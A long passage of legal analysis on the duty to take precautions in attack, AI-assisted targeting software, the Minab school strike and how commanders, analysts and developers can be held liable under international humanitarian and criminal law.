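The article's opening paragraph sets a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects in the conduct of military operations. Quéguiner (2006), then a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that this paragraph can create duties by itself, although many readers treat it as a preamble with no force of its own. He infers this from its wider scope. Constant care also covers troop movements and other activity before combat, whereas the paragraphs that follow apply only to attacks, meaning acts of violence against the enemy.

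Second, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must use the best means reasonably available, and the commander must be convinced by all the information at hand, but they don't have to guarantee the result. If time passes between the plan and the attack, someone has to update the information. Quéguiner criticises American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003, which relied on intercepted satellite phones, because a phone's location does not prove who is holding it. Software that infers a man's role from his phone records has a similar weakness.

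Planners must also choose weapons and methods that avoid incidental civilian harm, or at least minimise it. This covers the timing and direction of an attack as well as the size of the bomb. In 1991 American commanders advised pilots to attack urban bridges lengthwise, so that bombs that missed would fall into the river and not on houses. Quéguiner reads the rule as requiring a state to use the precise weapons it has when that is practically possible, but not to buy them. By the same reasoning, no state has to buy a program that compares its target list with a public map, but a force that already owns one would need a good reason not to use it.

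Under the rule of proportionality, planners must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they should expect is excessive compared with the military advantage. If several targets offer a similar advantage, planners must choose the one that endangers civilians least, for instance a remote stretch of telephone line instead of an exchange in a city.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies to everyone involved, including the crew. In April 1999 NATO planners began to doubt that a convoy they were bombing in Yugoslavia was military. They paused the bombing for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off the attack after receiving a report of civilian vehicles. Quéguiner approves of the pause but notes that the doubts should have arisen before the first bombs fell.

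Finally, attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Warnings can go out of date too. NATO warned the Yugoslav authorities on 12 April 1999 that it might bomb the Serbian television tower, and bombed it eleven days later, when the threat no longer seemed real. Civilians who ignore a warning keep their legal protection.

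Most of these duties depend on verifying the target. If the commander thinks the bakery is an unoccupied arms store, he or she has no reason to choose a small bomb, expect civilian deaths or warn anybody. One upstream error can therefore defeat four or five precautions, even if everyone applies them conscientiously.

### What counts as feasible?

The standard of what is practically possible in the circumstances does not specify which circumstances count. When states were signing the treaty, Britain proposed a reading that explicitly included circumstances relevant to military success. Critics feared that this would let armies put their own interests first, and Britain added humanitarian considerations when it ratified the treaty. Several other states adopted the amended version, and a later treaty on mines and booby traps includes it.

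According to Quéguiner, a state is responsible for a negligent act but not for a mistake made despite all feasible precautions. Which precautions are feasible depends on the time, staff and equipment available, so a patrol under fire may lawfully check less than a headquarters planning a war.

The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the Yugoslavia tribunal said that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily show that they are inadequate. For a target list, the equivalent figure would be the share of wrong entries that reviewers catch, so an armed force could not use this passage to defend its software just by showing that the list is 90% correct. Quéguiner adds that each incident still needs examination, and that repeated failures oblige a force to change its methods.

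### Doubt and confidence scores

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian (Article 50) and that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a school or a house, is not making an effective contribution to military action (Article 52). Quéguiner reads these presumptions together with the duty to verify, so an attacker in doubt must obtain more information before attacking. Bombing on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction.

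Suppose the program in the bakery case attaches a score of 0.92 to its label. If the developers have tested it well, about 92% of the test buildings with that score were arms stores. Staff can use the score to decide which entries to examine first, but they can't learn from it whether the test buildings resembled those in this city, or whether the report behind the label is two years old.

The score also does not answer the legal question. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The program measures how closely the building resembles known arms stores, so a building could score highly even if it had been empty for months.

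The remaining 8% is harder to deal with, because neither the treaty nor customary law sets a percentage at which doubt begins. The ICRC's phrase "reasonable certainty" leaves room for some doubt. How much doubt is acceptable must depend partly on how easily the attacker could remove it. For example, a commander who has five minutes to get a recent photograph that would settle the question cannot rely on the 92%.

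The presumption of civilian status applies only in cases of doubt, so it has no effect when a record is undated and its reader sees no reason to doubt it. Showing the date may therefore protect civilians more than adding a second decimal place to the score.

### Do the duties reach the people who build the list?

An analyst who accepts the label "arms store" in March may never hear about the attack in September. Whether Article 57 binds that analyst depends on the duty, because only one part of the article names the people it addresses.

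| Duty | Applies to | People named |
|---|---|---|
| Constant care | Military operations | None |
| Verification, choice of means, proportionality | Attacks | "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" |
| Cancellation | Attacks | None |
| Warning | Attacks that may affect civilians | None |
| Choice between similar targets | Attacks | None |

On the narrow reading, the detailed duties before an attack belong to the planners and commanders in the second row. They do not apply to a clerk who maintains a target database, because the database is reference material and nobody has yet planned an attack. This reading also holds that constant care does not extend the duties to the clerk, because the article's title, "Precautions in attack", limits all of its provisions. Quéguiner acknowledges this objection in a footnote. A practical merit of the narrow reading is that a commander cannot pass the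 duty to verify back to an intelligence agency.

The broad reading starts from the duty of constant care. Dorsey and Bo trace the duty to take precautions through the whole targeting cycle. They warn that treating proportionality as the main test weakens the earlier duties to prevent civilian harm and makes that harm easier to justify afterwards. If constant care applies throughout the cycle, it applies when a force chooses the data for its software and when an analyst accepts a target nomination.

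In the Asser Institute interview *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Bo says that military planners can select the datasets their targeting software uses and have it flag old data. She argues that if officers gave the software outdated information, their failure to configure it properly would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions. Boothby also thinks that the duty of constant care binds everyone involved in attacks. Quéguiner sees a separate level of liability at each link in the chain, and would hold intelligence services responsible for unreliable information.

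The broad reading is the better one for military staff, because the ICRC's commentary defines military operations as activities of the armed forces "with a view to combat", and a target record has hardly any other purpose. The reading is weaker for a company's engineers, who do not belong to the armed forces. It is also hard to apply to peacetime, when most target databases go out of date, since the rules on fighting apply only once there is an armed conflict. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to "ensure respect" for the law in peacetime too, but that phrase is too general to set a timetable for updating records.

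The duty of constant care is vague even in wartime. It does not specify whether an agency must review an entry every year or every five years. An agency that knows its records are unreliable and keeps using them has a weak defence, but the duty gives little guidance on cases between that and perfect diligence.

The choice between the readings matters most when a force's own earlier decisions have made checking impossible. Suppose a force dismisses half its analysts, buys software that produces 1,000 nominations a day, and then argues that nobody had time to verify them. Under the narrow reading, a court asks what the commander could have done on the morning of the attack, while under the broad reading it can also ask why the force left itself so little time. Even the narrow reading does not excuse a commander who decides to strike 1,000 targets on the first day, because that decision is part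 of planning the attack and the commander could have planned a smaller one.

### Does the software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of the same treaty applies even earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty plainly covers a new missile, but it is less clear whether it covers a program that nominates targets for existing missiles. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) cites a 2022 paper by Klaudia Klonowska about reviewing decision-support systems under this article.

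The argument against requiring a legal review is that the software injures nobody, and that maps and radios also help armies find targets. The argument for one is that the software counts as a "method" of warfare, because a program that determines which 2,780 people a reviewer considers killing changes how a force fights, arguably more than a slightly better bomb does. A sensible rule would be to require a review whenever the software's output can affect whom or what the force attacks. That would include Lavender, as its users described it, and exclude most software for ordering spare parts.

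Reviewers would have to approve the software for stated places, data and settings, and review it again when any of these changed. In the earlier example, the detector's precision fell from 65% to 31% when it moved to a district with fewer fighters, and an officer can change its threshold in seconds. A review of Maven as a video tool would have revealed little about its later role in targeting.

Article 36 does not bind the United States as a treaty rule. A force with no duty to review its software must still verify its targets, and its commanders cannot judge how much checking a target the software nominates needs unless someone has measured how often the software is wrong.

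### Can numbers settle proportionality?

Armed forces estimated civilian deaths by formula long before they used modern AI. Dorsey sees the new systems as a further step in a long effort to turn legal and ethical judgements into thresholds and statistical models. One such threshold is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher-level approval. Dorsey warns that such numbers can displace the judgement the law requires, and that an attack may be illegal even if the algorithm's output justifies it.

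Suppose the cut-off is five expected civilian deaths. A strike expected to kill four civilians passes even if its only purpose is to destroy a lorry full of old rifles. A strike expected to kill six is referred upwards even if it would stop a missile aimed at a city. The first may be disproportionate and the second lawful, because the rule compares civilian harm with military advantage and the cut-off counts only the harm. Forty strikes that are each expected to kill two civilians would all pass too, although together they would be expected to kill 80.

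An average can hide doubt about whether the target is lawful. Suppose a planner thinks the building is 90% likely to be an arms store, where the bomb would kill one civilian, and 10% likely to be a bakery, where it would kill eight. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8, or 1.7, which is well below the cut-off. But the planner has wrongly treated the chance that the target is unlawful as a small addition to the incidental harm. The law requires the planner to address that doubt by verifying the building before weighing the harm.

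Defenders of numerical estimates can reply that a commander who must write down "four deaths" has at least had to think about who is in the building, and that investigators can later compare the estimate with the number who died. Intuition leaves no such record and varies between commanders. An officer who has lost friends that week, for example, may see every military advantage as enormous. Some military lawyers also argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it, so machines might one day do it.

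The reply is persuasive about expected harm, which people can estimate and check. It does not work for judging whether that harm is "excessive", because military advantage and deaths cannot be measured in the same unit. Software can help a commander by estimating that between two and nine people are probably inside and showing why the range is so wide. Somebody then has to decide whether destroying this arms store tonight is worth the expected harm, and be able to explain the decision.

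### A batch of 100 nominations

Suppose a commander receives 100 target nominations, 20 of which rest on information more than five years old. Five years is not a legal limit. Information about a warehouse, which can change tenants in a week, is likely to go out of date sooner than information about a runway, which is rarely replaced by a school.

Suppose first that the commander has a day to spare and two analysts who can each work ten hours. Spending 30 minutes on each of the 20 old entries takes ten of their 20 hours and leaves seven and a half minutes for each of the other 80. These checks are feasible, so the commander must order them or something equally good. Suppose the analysts confirm 14 of the old entries, find that three buildings are now in civilian use, and cannot decide about the last three. The three civilian buildings come off the list, and so do the three doubtful ones unless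 someone learns more. The same rules apply to the 80 newer entries, since a recent report can also be wrong.

If the commander has only ten minutes, each entry gets six seconds. That may be enough for the 80 if other people have verified them and the file shows how and when. Quéguiner accepts that decision-makers cannot know every target personally and will usually rely on what intelligence staff tell them. But nobody has verified the 20 old entries, and the commander could not verify them even by spending the whole ten minutes on them, at 30 seconds each.

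A lack of time reduces how much checking a commander must do, but it does not make suspicion a sufficient ground for attack. The commander should approve the verified targets and hold back the 20 unverified ones. Even if each old entry has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36% (0.95^20), so a commander who approves them together will probably bomb at least one building by mistake.

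The reason for the deadline also matters. If one of the 20 is a missile launcher preparing to fire, people could die if the attack is delayed. Quéguiner accepts a faster assessment for such targets, using criteria set in advance, provided the attacker can still take practical precautions. An aircraft's departure time is a much weaker reason to rush an attack on a building that has stood for five years, since the building will usually still be there the next day.

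Different rules would apply if the 100 people were nominated for detention. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, an occupying power may intern a civilian only for imperative reasons of security, must allow an appeal, and must review the case periodically, if possible every six months. If there is doubt whether a captured person who took part in the fighting is a prisoner of war, the Third Convention protects that person as one until a competent tribunal decides. A risk score might prompt an inquiry, but resembling a fighter is not in itself a reason to detain someone. Unlike the victim of a strike, a detainee can challenge a mistake, for example by telling the reviewers that he is a baker.

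### Did the attack on Minab meet the standard?

Orenstein separates two possible breaches at Minab. The first concerns the duty of distinction. The school was a civilian object, so an attack directed at it was unlawful on its face, whatever the attackers believed. But the United States considers the duty satisfied if the attacker had a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful. Nobody has shown that the officers acted in bad faith, so under the American view, the case depends on whether their belief was reasonable.

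The second possible breach is the failure to verify the target, which Orenstein treats as a violation in itself. The target was a fixed building, and unclassified satellite images showed that it had been converted to civilian use. He finds it hard to reconcile relying on records that were years out of date with doing "everything feasible". Under American doctrine, targeting officers were also supposed to consult all available intelligence and not simply accept an inherited database entry. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. An article in Lawfare adds that failing to keep lists of protected sites up to date could itself violate the law of war.

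Boothby stresses that the strike came on the first day of the war, after a long military build-up that gave planners "every incentive and opportunity" to choose targets carefully. He also insists that investigators judge the planners by the information available to them at the time, and asks which sources the planners did not consult and why.

Both men wrote in March, before CNN's sources said that the records were marked in the databases as needing an update. If those sources are right, the commanders had a specific reason to doubt the entry, which makes their belief harder to call reasonable. Their best defence would be that they had too few analysts to check everything and had to hit many targets before Iran could react. That could justify checking the launchers first, but it would not explain why an unchecked building, which could not move, had to be on the first day's list.

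The later missiles raise a separate question under the duty to suspend an attack. Orenstein asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first explosion. If the whole sequence was programmed in advance, people may have had no chance to notice the children and stop the attack. A force that plans an attack this way needs to be especially sure of the target beforehand.

Boothby also criticises Iran for placing the school so close to the base. He thinks this clearly breached Article 58, which requires a defender to take precautions for civilians under its control. The criticism is fair, but it does not release the attacker from the duty to verify. It would also matter more if a missile aimed at the base had gone astray, whereas the evidence suggests the school was itself a target.

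AI matters here mainly because it affects what the officers could reasonably believe. Orenstein suggests that a system like Maven may have "laundered" the old classification by giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* doubts that investigators can separate human error from the effects of software that shapes how people process intelligence, and Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that such systems amplify existing failures. If Maven's map hid the age of the record, that would help excuse the officer who trusted it but count against whoever configured the map. It would do little to excuse the United States, since on Bo's argument the poor configuration is itself a breach.

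In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) says the UN investigators concluded that the United States had committed war crimes, but could have made a more convincing case. In *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, Trumbull (2026) argues that the law of armed conflict is not suited to giving the public quick answers after attacks that kill civilians. The Minab strike supports this argument, because whether it was lawful depends on what the officers knew and could have checked, and the Pentagon has not released the file. More than eight months after the strike, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, were still working from the available evidence to determine whether it had broken the law.

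## When can commanders and those who approve strikes be prosecuted?

If the commander in the bakery case skipped a feasible check, the attack breached the duty to verify the target. That breach alone does not make the commander a war criminal, because the ICC's Rome Statute does not list a failure to take precautions as a crime. A prosecutor would have to prove that the commander knowingly attacked civilians, and the program's "arms store" label for the building would be evidence against that.

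### What the approving officer has to know

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires both intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends an act if they mean to do it, and a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They must also know the relevant circumstances, which for an attack on civilians means knowing that the target is civilian.

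The commander meant to bomb the building but did not know that it was a bakery. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element, as this one does. The same reasoning applies to the analyst and the crew, and to mistakes about how many people an attack will kill. It is a separate war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will do clearly excessive incidental harm. If software predicted one death and the bomb killed eight people, a commander who believed the prediction did not know that the harm would be clearly excessive.

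Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, ask whether relying on faulty AI output is a reasonable mistake of fact. Article 32 of the Rome Statute does not mention reasonableness. A commander who honestly believed the AI's label lacks knowledge even if he was careless. Reasonableness still matters as evidence, because judges will doubt that anyone sincerely held an absurd belief.

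German prosecutors applied similar reasoning to a human source. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near the Afghan city of Kunduz that killed dozens of civilians who had come to collect fuel. An informant had told Klein's staff that only insurgents were there, and the prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because Klein had believed the informant. A targeting program could take the informant's place in such a case. Klein's staff asked the informant several times whether only insurgents were there, but an analyst can't question a two-word label.

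Mistakes of law get less protection than mistakes of fact. Suppose software correctly identifies a man as a clerk in a Hamas-run ministry, and a commander orders his death in the belief that anyone who works for Hamas is a lawful target. The commander has the facts right, and Article 32 of the Rome Statute does not excuse ignorance that such an attack is a crime. It makes an exception for legal mistakes that negate the mental element of the crime, and a defence lawyer would try to use it.

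Mistake of fact is also no defence when the software is right and the commander knows what the attack will do. Scharf and Bazzy describe an Israeli strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. An experimental AI tool had worked out his approximate location from intercepted calls. Officers approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and it killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. A prosecution would depend on whether the officers knew that this harm was clearly excessive, a judgement nobody could blame on the tool.

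### Known error rates and ignored warnings

A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway. Courts differ on whether that is enough for a war crime. Trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for unlawful killing, but not gross negligence. Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's statute includes neither, according to the Case Matrix Network, which provides legal guidance on international crimes.

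ICC judges have disagreed about how likely a person must think a crime is before they count as intending it. In 2007 a pre-trial chamber thought that intent could cover a person who foresees a substantial likelihood of the crime and accepts it. Another chamber rejected that reading in 2009, and in 2014 the Appeals Chamber equated the standard with virtual certainty. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, reads the current law as requiring direct intent for crimes such as attacking civilians. She expects AI to push courts towards tests based on knowledge and risk, but as of May 2025 no court had tried anyone for a war crime involving AI targeting.

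Suppose a commander approves 1,000 nominations from a system that the commander knows is wrong one time in ten. Some of the targets are virtually certain to be civilian. A prosecutor could argue that the commander therefore knew attacks on civilians would occur in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that each strike is a separate attack, and that the commander thought each target was 90% likely to be lawful. The defence would probably win, because the prosecutor's argument would also make a war criminal of any general who fires 1,000 shells knowing that some will miss.

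That defence becomes weaker as the error rate rises. In the earlier table, moving from the original threshold to the loose one added 100 fighters and 1,960 civilians to the list, so each added person has a 95% chance of being a civilian. An officer who knows these figures and orders strikes on the added names can hardly believe that a particular man is a fighter, even if the officer hopes so.

The Yugoslavia tribunal drew a similar inference about Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader who ordered a cluster rocket attack on Zagreb in 1995. The rockets were too inaccurate to hit a specific target in a city, and the judges treated the shelling as an attack on civilians. There is no agreed error rate at which a targeting system becomes comparable to those rockets. Bo asks whether the figure for an autonomous weapon would be 50% or 70% and finds wide disagreement.

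A warning about a particular entry is better evidence than an error rate, because it concerns the building that the commander is about to hit. At Minab, if CNN's sources are right, commanders used records that were marked as needing an update. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, a prosecutor could argue that they accepted the risk of killing civilians. Under Article 30, the prosecutor would need evidence that somebody had seen the playground, or had avoided looking at the image for fear of what it would show. Knowing that the record was old would not amount to knowing that the building was a school, since many old records of naval buildings are still correct. Some national courts treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, but it is unclear whether the ICC would.

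Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute, so a trial over Minab would more likely be an American court-martial. The crimes under American military law include negligent homicide and involuntary manslaughter through culpable negligence, neither of which requires the accused to have known that the victims were civilians. Prosecutors hardly ever bring such charges over a strike that the armed forces approved, partly because killing in a lawful military operation is not a crime and the defence will argue that the operation was lawful.

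### When superiors answer for others' crimes

Senior officers who never saw the target file may still be liable under command responsibility. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro 2023) traces the doctrine's treaty basis to Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I. Article 87 obliges commanders to prevent breaches by those under their control and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a superior criminally responsible for crimes by subordinates under his or her effective control if the superior knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures against them. Article 28 also requires a causal link, as discussed earlier.

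Effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes, or refer them to the authorities. Judges ask, for example, whether the superior could give orders and have them obeyed, discipline or replace people, and deploy or withdraw units. A commander normally has this power over staff officers and crews, but often not over the people who made the upstream error. The target database in the Minab case belonged to the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose analysts Central Command could not discipline.

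The required knowledge depends on the treaty and on the kind of superior.

| Rule | Superior | What the superior must have known about the crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86 | Any superior | Knew, or had information that should have led to that conclusion |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(a) | Military commander | Knew or should have known |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(b) | Civilian superior | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it |

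Suppose analysts knowingly approve civilians as targets to meet a quota, and their general never asks for the file containing complaints about this. Under Article 28(a), the general's failure to ask may itself be culpable. Under Article 86, which is more lenient, the general's liability depends on whether the complaints count as information he or she had. A defence minister in the same position would not be liable under Article 28(b) unless he or she had seen clear signs of the practice and consciously ignored them.

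Under all three rules, the commander's knowledge must be about wrongdoing by people. A general who reads in a test report that one in ten of the software's nominations is wrong learns that the software makes mistakes, but those mistakes are not crimes.

### Bemba and the duty to act

The leading case on the third element is Bemba's appeal, which the ICC (2018) decided by three votes to two. A trial chamber had sentenced him to 18 years in prison for murder, rape and pillaging by troops he had sent to the Central African Republic in 2002. Bemba had set up an inquiry, and a court-martial in his movement had tried a handful of soldiers for pillaging. He had also written to the United Nations representative in that country. The trial judges found these measures inadequate and listed others he could have taken, including better training, closer supervision and moving his troops away from civilians.

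The majority on appeal held that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure. Commanders may consider the effect on current operations and choose the least disruptive measure they can reasonably expect to work. The judges warned against hindsight and required a trial chamber to identify the specific measure that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken in the circumstances.

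The ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018) lists seven errors by the trial chamber. One was blaming Bemba for the poor results of inquiries only because he had ordered them. Another was judging his measures against all the crimes his troops had allegedly committed, when the prosecution had proved only a limited number. The two dissenting judges called the majority's analysis deeply flawed. They objected that the majority accepted Bemba's account of his difficulties uncritically, although he could not point to any attempted investigation that had proved impossible.

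Under this judgment, the general whose analysts approve civilians as targets to meet a quota has some discretion in how to respond. A prosecutor could not secure a conviction just by listing measures the general might have taken, such as hiring more analysts, raising the threshold or slowing the campaign. The case would be stronger if the prosecutor proved that the general heard about the practice in March and could have required a second source for every name by the next morning. If the general had sent a stern memo instead, the court would ask whether a reasonable commander could have expected it to work, and would not decide that question solely on the fact that the memo failed.

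### Why most upstream errors never get that far

The quota example assumed that the analysts knew they were approving civilians as targets. When the error is upstream, they usually don't know, so the last element of command responsibility, a crime by a subordinate, is missing. Spadaro explains that the subordinate must have committed every element of the crime, including the mental element, and be punishable for it. The analyst who believed the label "arms store" committed no war crime, and neither did the crew, so there is no crime for which their superior could be responsible under Article 28.

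This holds even if the superior behaved badly. A general may know and approve of analysts spending 20 seconds on each name, and may suppress every complaint. If the analysts honestly believe that the names belong to fighters, the general has tolerated a dangerous practice but not a crime. This is perverse, because superiors are better protected the more thoroughly the software misleads their subordinates.

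Autonomous weapons raise the additional question of whether the weapon's attack counts as anyone's act, which Gaeta examines in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*. Decision support avoids this problem because one person orders the attack and another carries it out, but the guilty mind needed for prosecution is missing.

The gap does not protect a commander who knows that the building is a bakery and lets the false label pass so that the crew will bomb it. Under the Rome Statute, that commander has committed the crime through the crew, whether or not the crew is guilty of anything, so the prosecutor doesn't need command responsibility. The gap also doesn't protect a superior when analysts themselves commit a crime. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's broader standard, recklessly approving names might be a crime, and a superior who knew of it and did nothing could then be liable as well.

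### Can software be a subordinate?

Scharf and Bazzy propose to close the gap by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". They list three duties a commander has in overseeing soldiers and adapt each to software. The duty to train becomes a duty to design, test and update the system so that it complies with the law. The duty to intervene to prevent violations becomes a duty to monitor the system and override or halt it when necessary. The duty to punish applies to the people behind the system, since punishing a program is pointless. A commander who should have known that the system would cause violations and did not act would be criminally liable.

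They would apply this to developers, procurement officers and operators as well as commanders. In their view, each of these people exercises a kind of command over part of the system, and often influences the choice of target more than any officer in the field does. They are right about the influence, since whoever set the threshold in the earlier table affected more lives than any single analyst did.

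*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) compares a commander's control over an autonomous weapon to control over soldiers, because the commander can direct, limit or withdraw both. Spadaro replies that commanders do this with every weapon, including missiles, which no one considers subordinates. Unlike software, soldiers bring common sense and a basic morality to their training, and the threat of punishment can deter them. Nor can a commander give software the responsibility that a subordinate officer carries.

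The requirement of an underlying crime is a bigger obstacle. Software cannot intend or know anything in the sense that Article 30 requires, so a program that mislabels a bakery as a military target commits no crime. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI lacks agency and intent, and say that prosecutors should look for blameworthy people. But if one of those people committed a crime, that person is the subordinate, and there is no need to treat the program as one. If none of them did, there is still no underlying crime, even if the program is called a subordinate.

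The proposal to extend command responsibility to developers and procurement officers raises further problems. An engineer who left the company two years ago cannot halt the software, and a procurement officer who signed the contract usually has no say in how analysts use it, so neither has effective control. The proposal would also judge civilian programmers by whether they should have known of the danger, which is the standard for military commanders. Article 28(b) requires more than that to convict civilian superiors, including defence ministers.

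Scharf and Bazzy think judges could adopt their approach without a new treaty. They reject strict liability (punishment without proof of fault), partly because it would require amending the Rome Statute, and they worry that states might use new negotiations to weaken the Geneva Conventions. Their own proposal has a similar difficulty, because the Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. Holding an officer liable for a "crime" that no person committed looks very much like such an extension. The second half of their proposal, which treats AI systems as "digital co-perpetrators" and the people behind them as accessories, belongs with the law of complicity.

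The doctrine of command responsibility is still useful for its list of duties. Spadaro also thinks it helps define what superiors must do to prevent war crimes when their forces use such weapons. Testing a targeting system, monitoring it and being ready to stop it are clear tasks, and an armed force can order commanders to do them without treating the system as a soldier.

*Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) argues that the existing doctrines of command and state responsibility are sufficient. In West's view, the main task is to define what commanders need before they can rely on an AI system for which they are legally liable, and she proposes predictability, training and discipline. She is right that the law can deal with a commander who deliberately misuses a targeting system. But for honest mistakes her argument has to rely on state responsibility,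 because command responsibility does not cover them.

### Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul

Three American errors show what happens in practice when people attack the wrong target in good faith. In each case, bad information or misinterpretation came before the decision to fire, though modern AI did not cause any of the errors.

In 1999, bombs intended for a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency in Belgrade hit the Chinese embassy and killed three Chinese citizens. An intelligence officer had estimated the agency's position by comparing street numbers on parallel roads, a method meant for finding one's way on the ground, and mistakenly identified the embassy's location as the agency's. The databases that should have caught the error did not contain the embassy's new address. Another officer doubted the location and raised concerns before the attack, but it went ahead.

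The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing for the war crimes prosecutor in The Hague recommended no investigation. It thought the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. This is like the bakery case, with human analysts in place of the program. The committee did not suggest prosecuting the officials who made the error.

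The Central Intelligence Agency dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. The consequences were much greater for the United States, which apologised and paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the building.

In October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz for about half an hour, killing at least 42 people. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without it. They were looking for a nearby building that Taliban fighters had seized. When the coordinates led them to an open field, they chose the hospital because it seemed to match a verbal description. Later the aircraft's targeting system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept to the description. Headquarters had the hospital's coordinates before the gunship opened fire but did not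 compare them with the no-strike list in time.

The military's investigation found that some of those involved had broken the law of war and the rules of engagement. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures ranging from counselling and retraining to reprimands and removal from command. Nobody faced a criminal trial. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, explained that the term "war crime" is usually reserved for intentional acts. That fairly describes Article 30 but not the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, under which a prosecutor could at least have considered whether firing on an unverified building was reckless.

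In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would punish nobody for the drone strike in Kabul that August. The drone crew had followed an aid worker's white Toyota for hours, believing he was preparing a bomb attack, and had mistaken water containers for explosives. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Scharf and Bazzy count the strike as a misidentification caused by overreliance on data. An Air Force review attributed the error to confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of law, including the law of war.

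The reviewers in Kabul saw a series of steps that looked reasonable but led to a terrible result. Bo cites the law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how this happens. In their account, the person who estimates casualties feels pushed by the commander, while the commander relies on the estimate and the intelligence, so each can sincerely believe the fault lies elsewhere. Bo objects to treating such outcomes as inevitable, because calling them "mistakes" can hide failures in the whole system. Such failures are a good reason to investigate the system, but they do not show that any individual had the guilty mind a prosecutor would need to prove.

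### Military discipline

Discipline is the usual alternative because it can punish ordinary negligence. Under American military law, service members commit dereliction of duty if they neglect a duty they knew or should have known about. A court-martial can try this offence, but in minor cases a commander can impose extra duties, loss of pay or a reduction in rank without a trial. Reprimands and removal from command are administrative measures that require no criminal charge, although they can end a career.

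Disciplinary measures suit upstream errors. An armed force can discipline an analyst for accepting a flag without the required second source, even if nobody has died. It can also act against a planner, a legal adviser and a general over the same strike without deciding which of them made the decisive mistake. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I refers to a superior's "penal or disciplinary responsibility" for subordinates' breaches, and a breach of the Protocol, such as failing to verify a target, need not be a crime.

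Discipline has serious disadvantages. The organisation that made the mistake investigates itself, usually in secret, and the families of the dead have no say. A reprimand seems trivial beside 42 deaths. Commanders also cannot discipline the political leaders who demand more targets, and they can do little about a contractor's engineers beyond asking the company to remove them.

Discipline can also fall on the wrong person. Bo cites research on aviation accidents finding that as automated systems took over more of the flying, investigators kept blaming the pilots. An analyst who has 20 seconds for each name is in much the same position. Punishing that analyst for failing to identify a civilian is unfair if a superior set the pace, and it leaves the pace unchanged.

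Whether anyone can be punished also depends on how an armed force writes its own rules. The Kunduz crew and their headquarters had broken existing rules, so the military had grounds to punish them, whereas the review of the Kabul strike found no such violation. If standing orders allow analysts to accept a program's label without a second source, an analyst who does so has not neglected a duty, even if many people die. American doctrine made target vetting optional, so the officers who went without it at Minab may not have disobeyed anyone, unless someone had specifically ordered it.

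## Can analysts, developers and suppliers be held liable?

Most people who shape a target list command nobody, so command responsibility does not apply to them unless courts accept the proposal to treat developers as commanders. To charge an analyst, an engineer or a company director, a prosecutor usually has to rely on complicity. Victims can also sue for compensation, and a supplier can try to prevent harm by limiting in its contract how the customer may use the software.

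### What makes someone an accomplice?

Under customary international law, a person is an accomplice to a crime if they give help or encouragement that has a substantial effect on it, knowing that this will assist the person who commits it. The Yugoslavia tribunal set out this test in 1998 in the case of Anto Furundžija, a Bosnian Croat commander. An accomplice does not have to want the crime to happen, or to know exactly which crime will follow. An accomplice who realises that one of several crimes will probably be committed is liable if one of them is.

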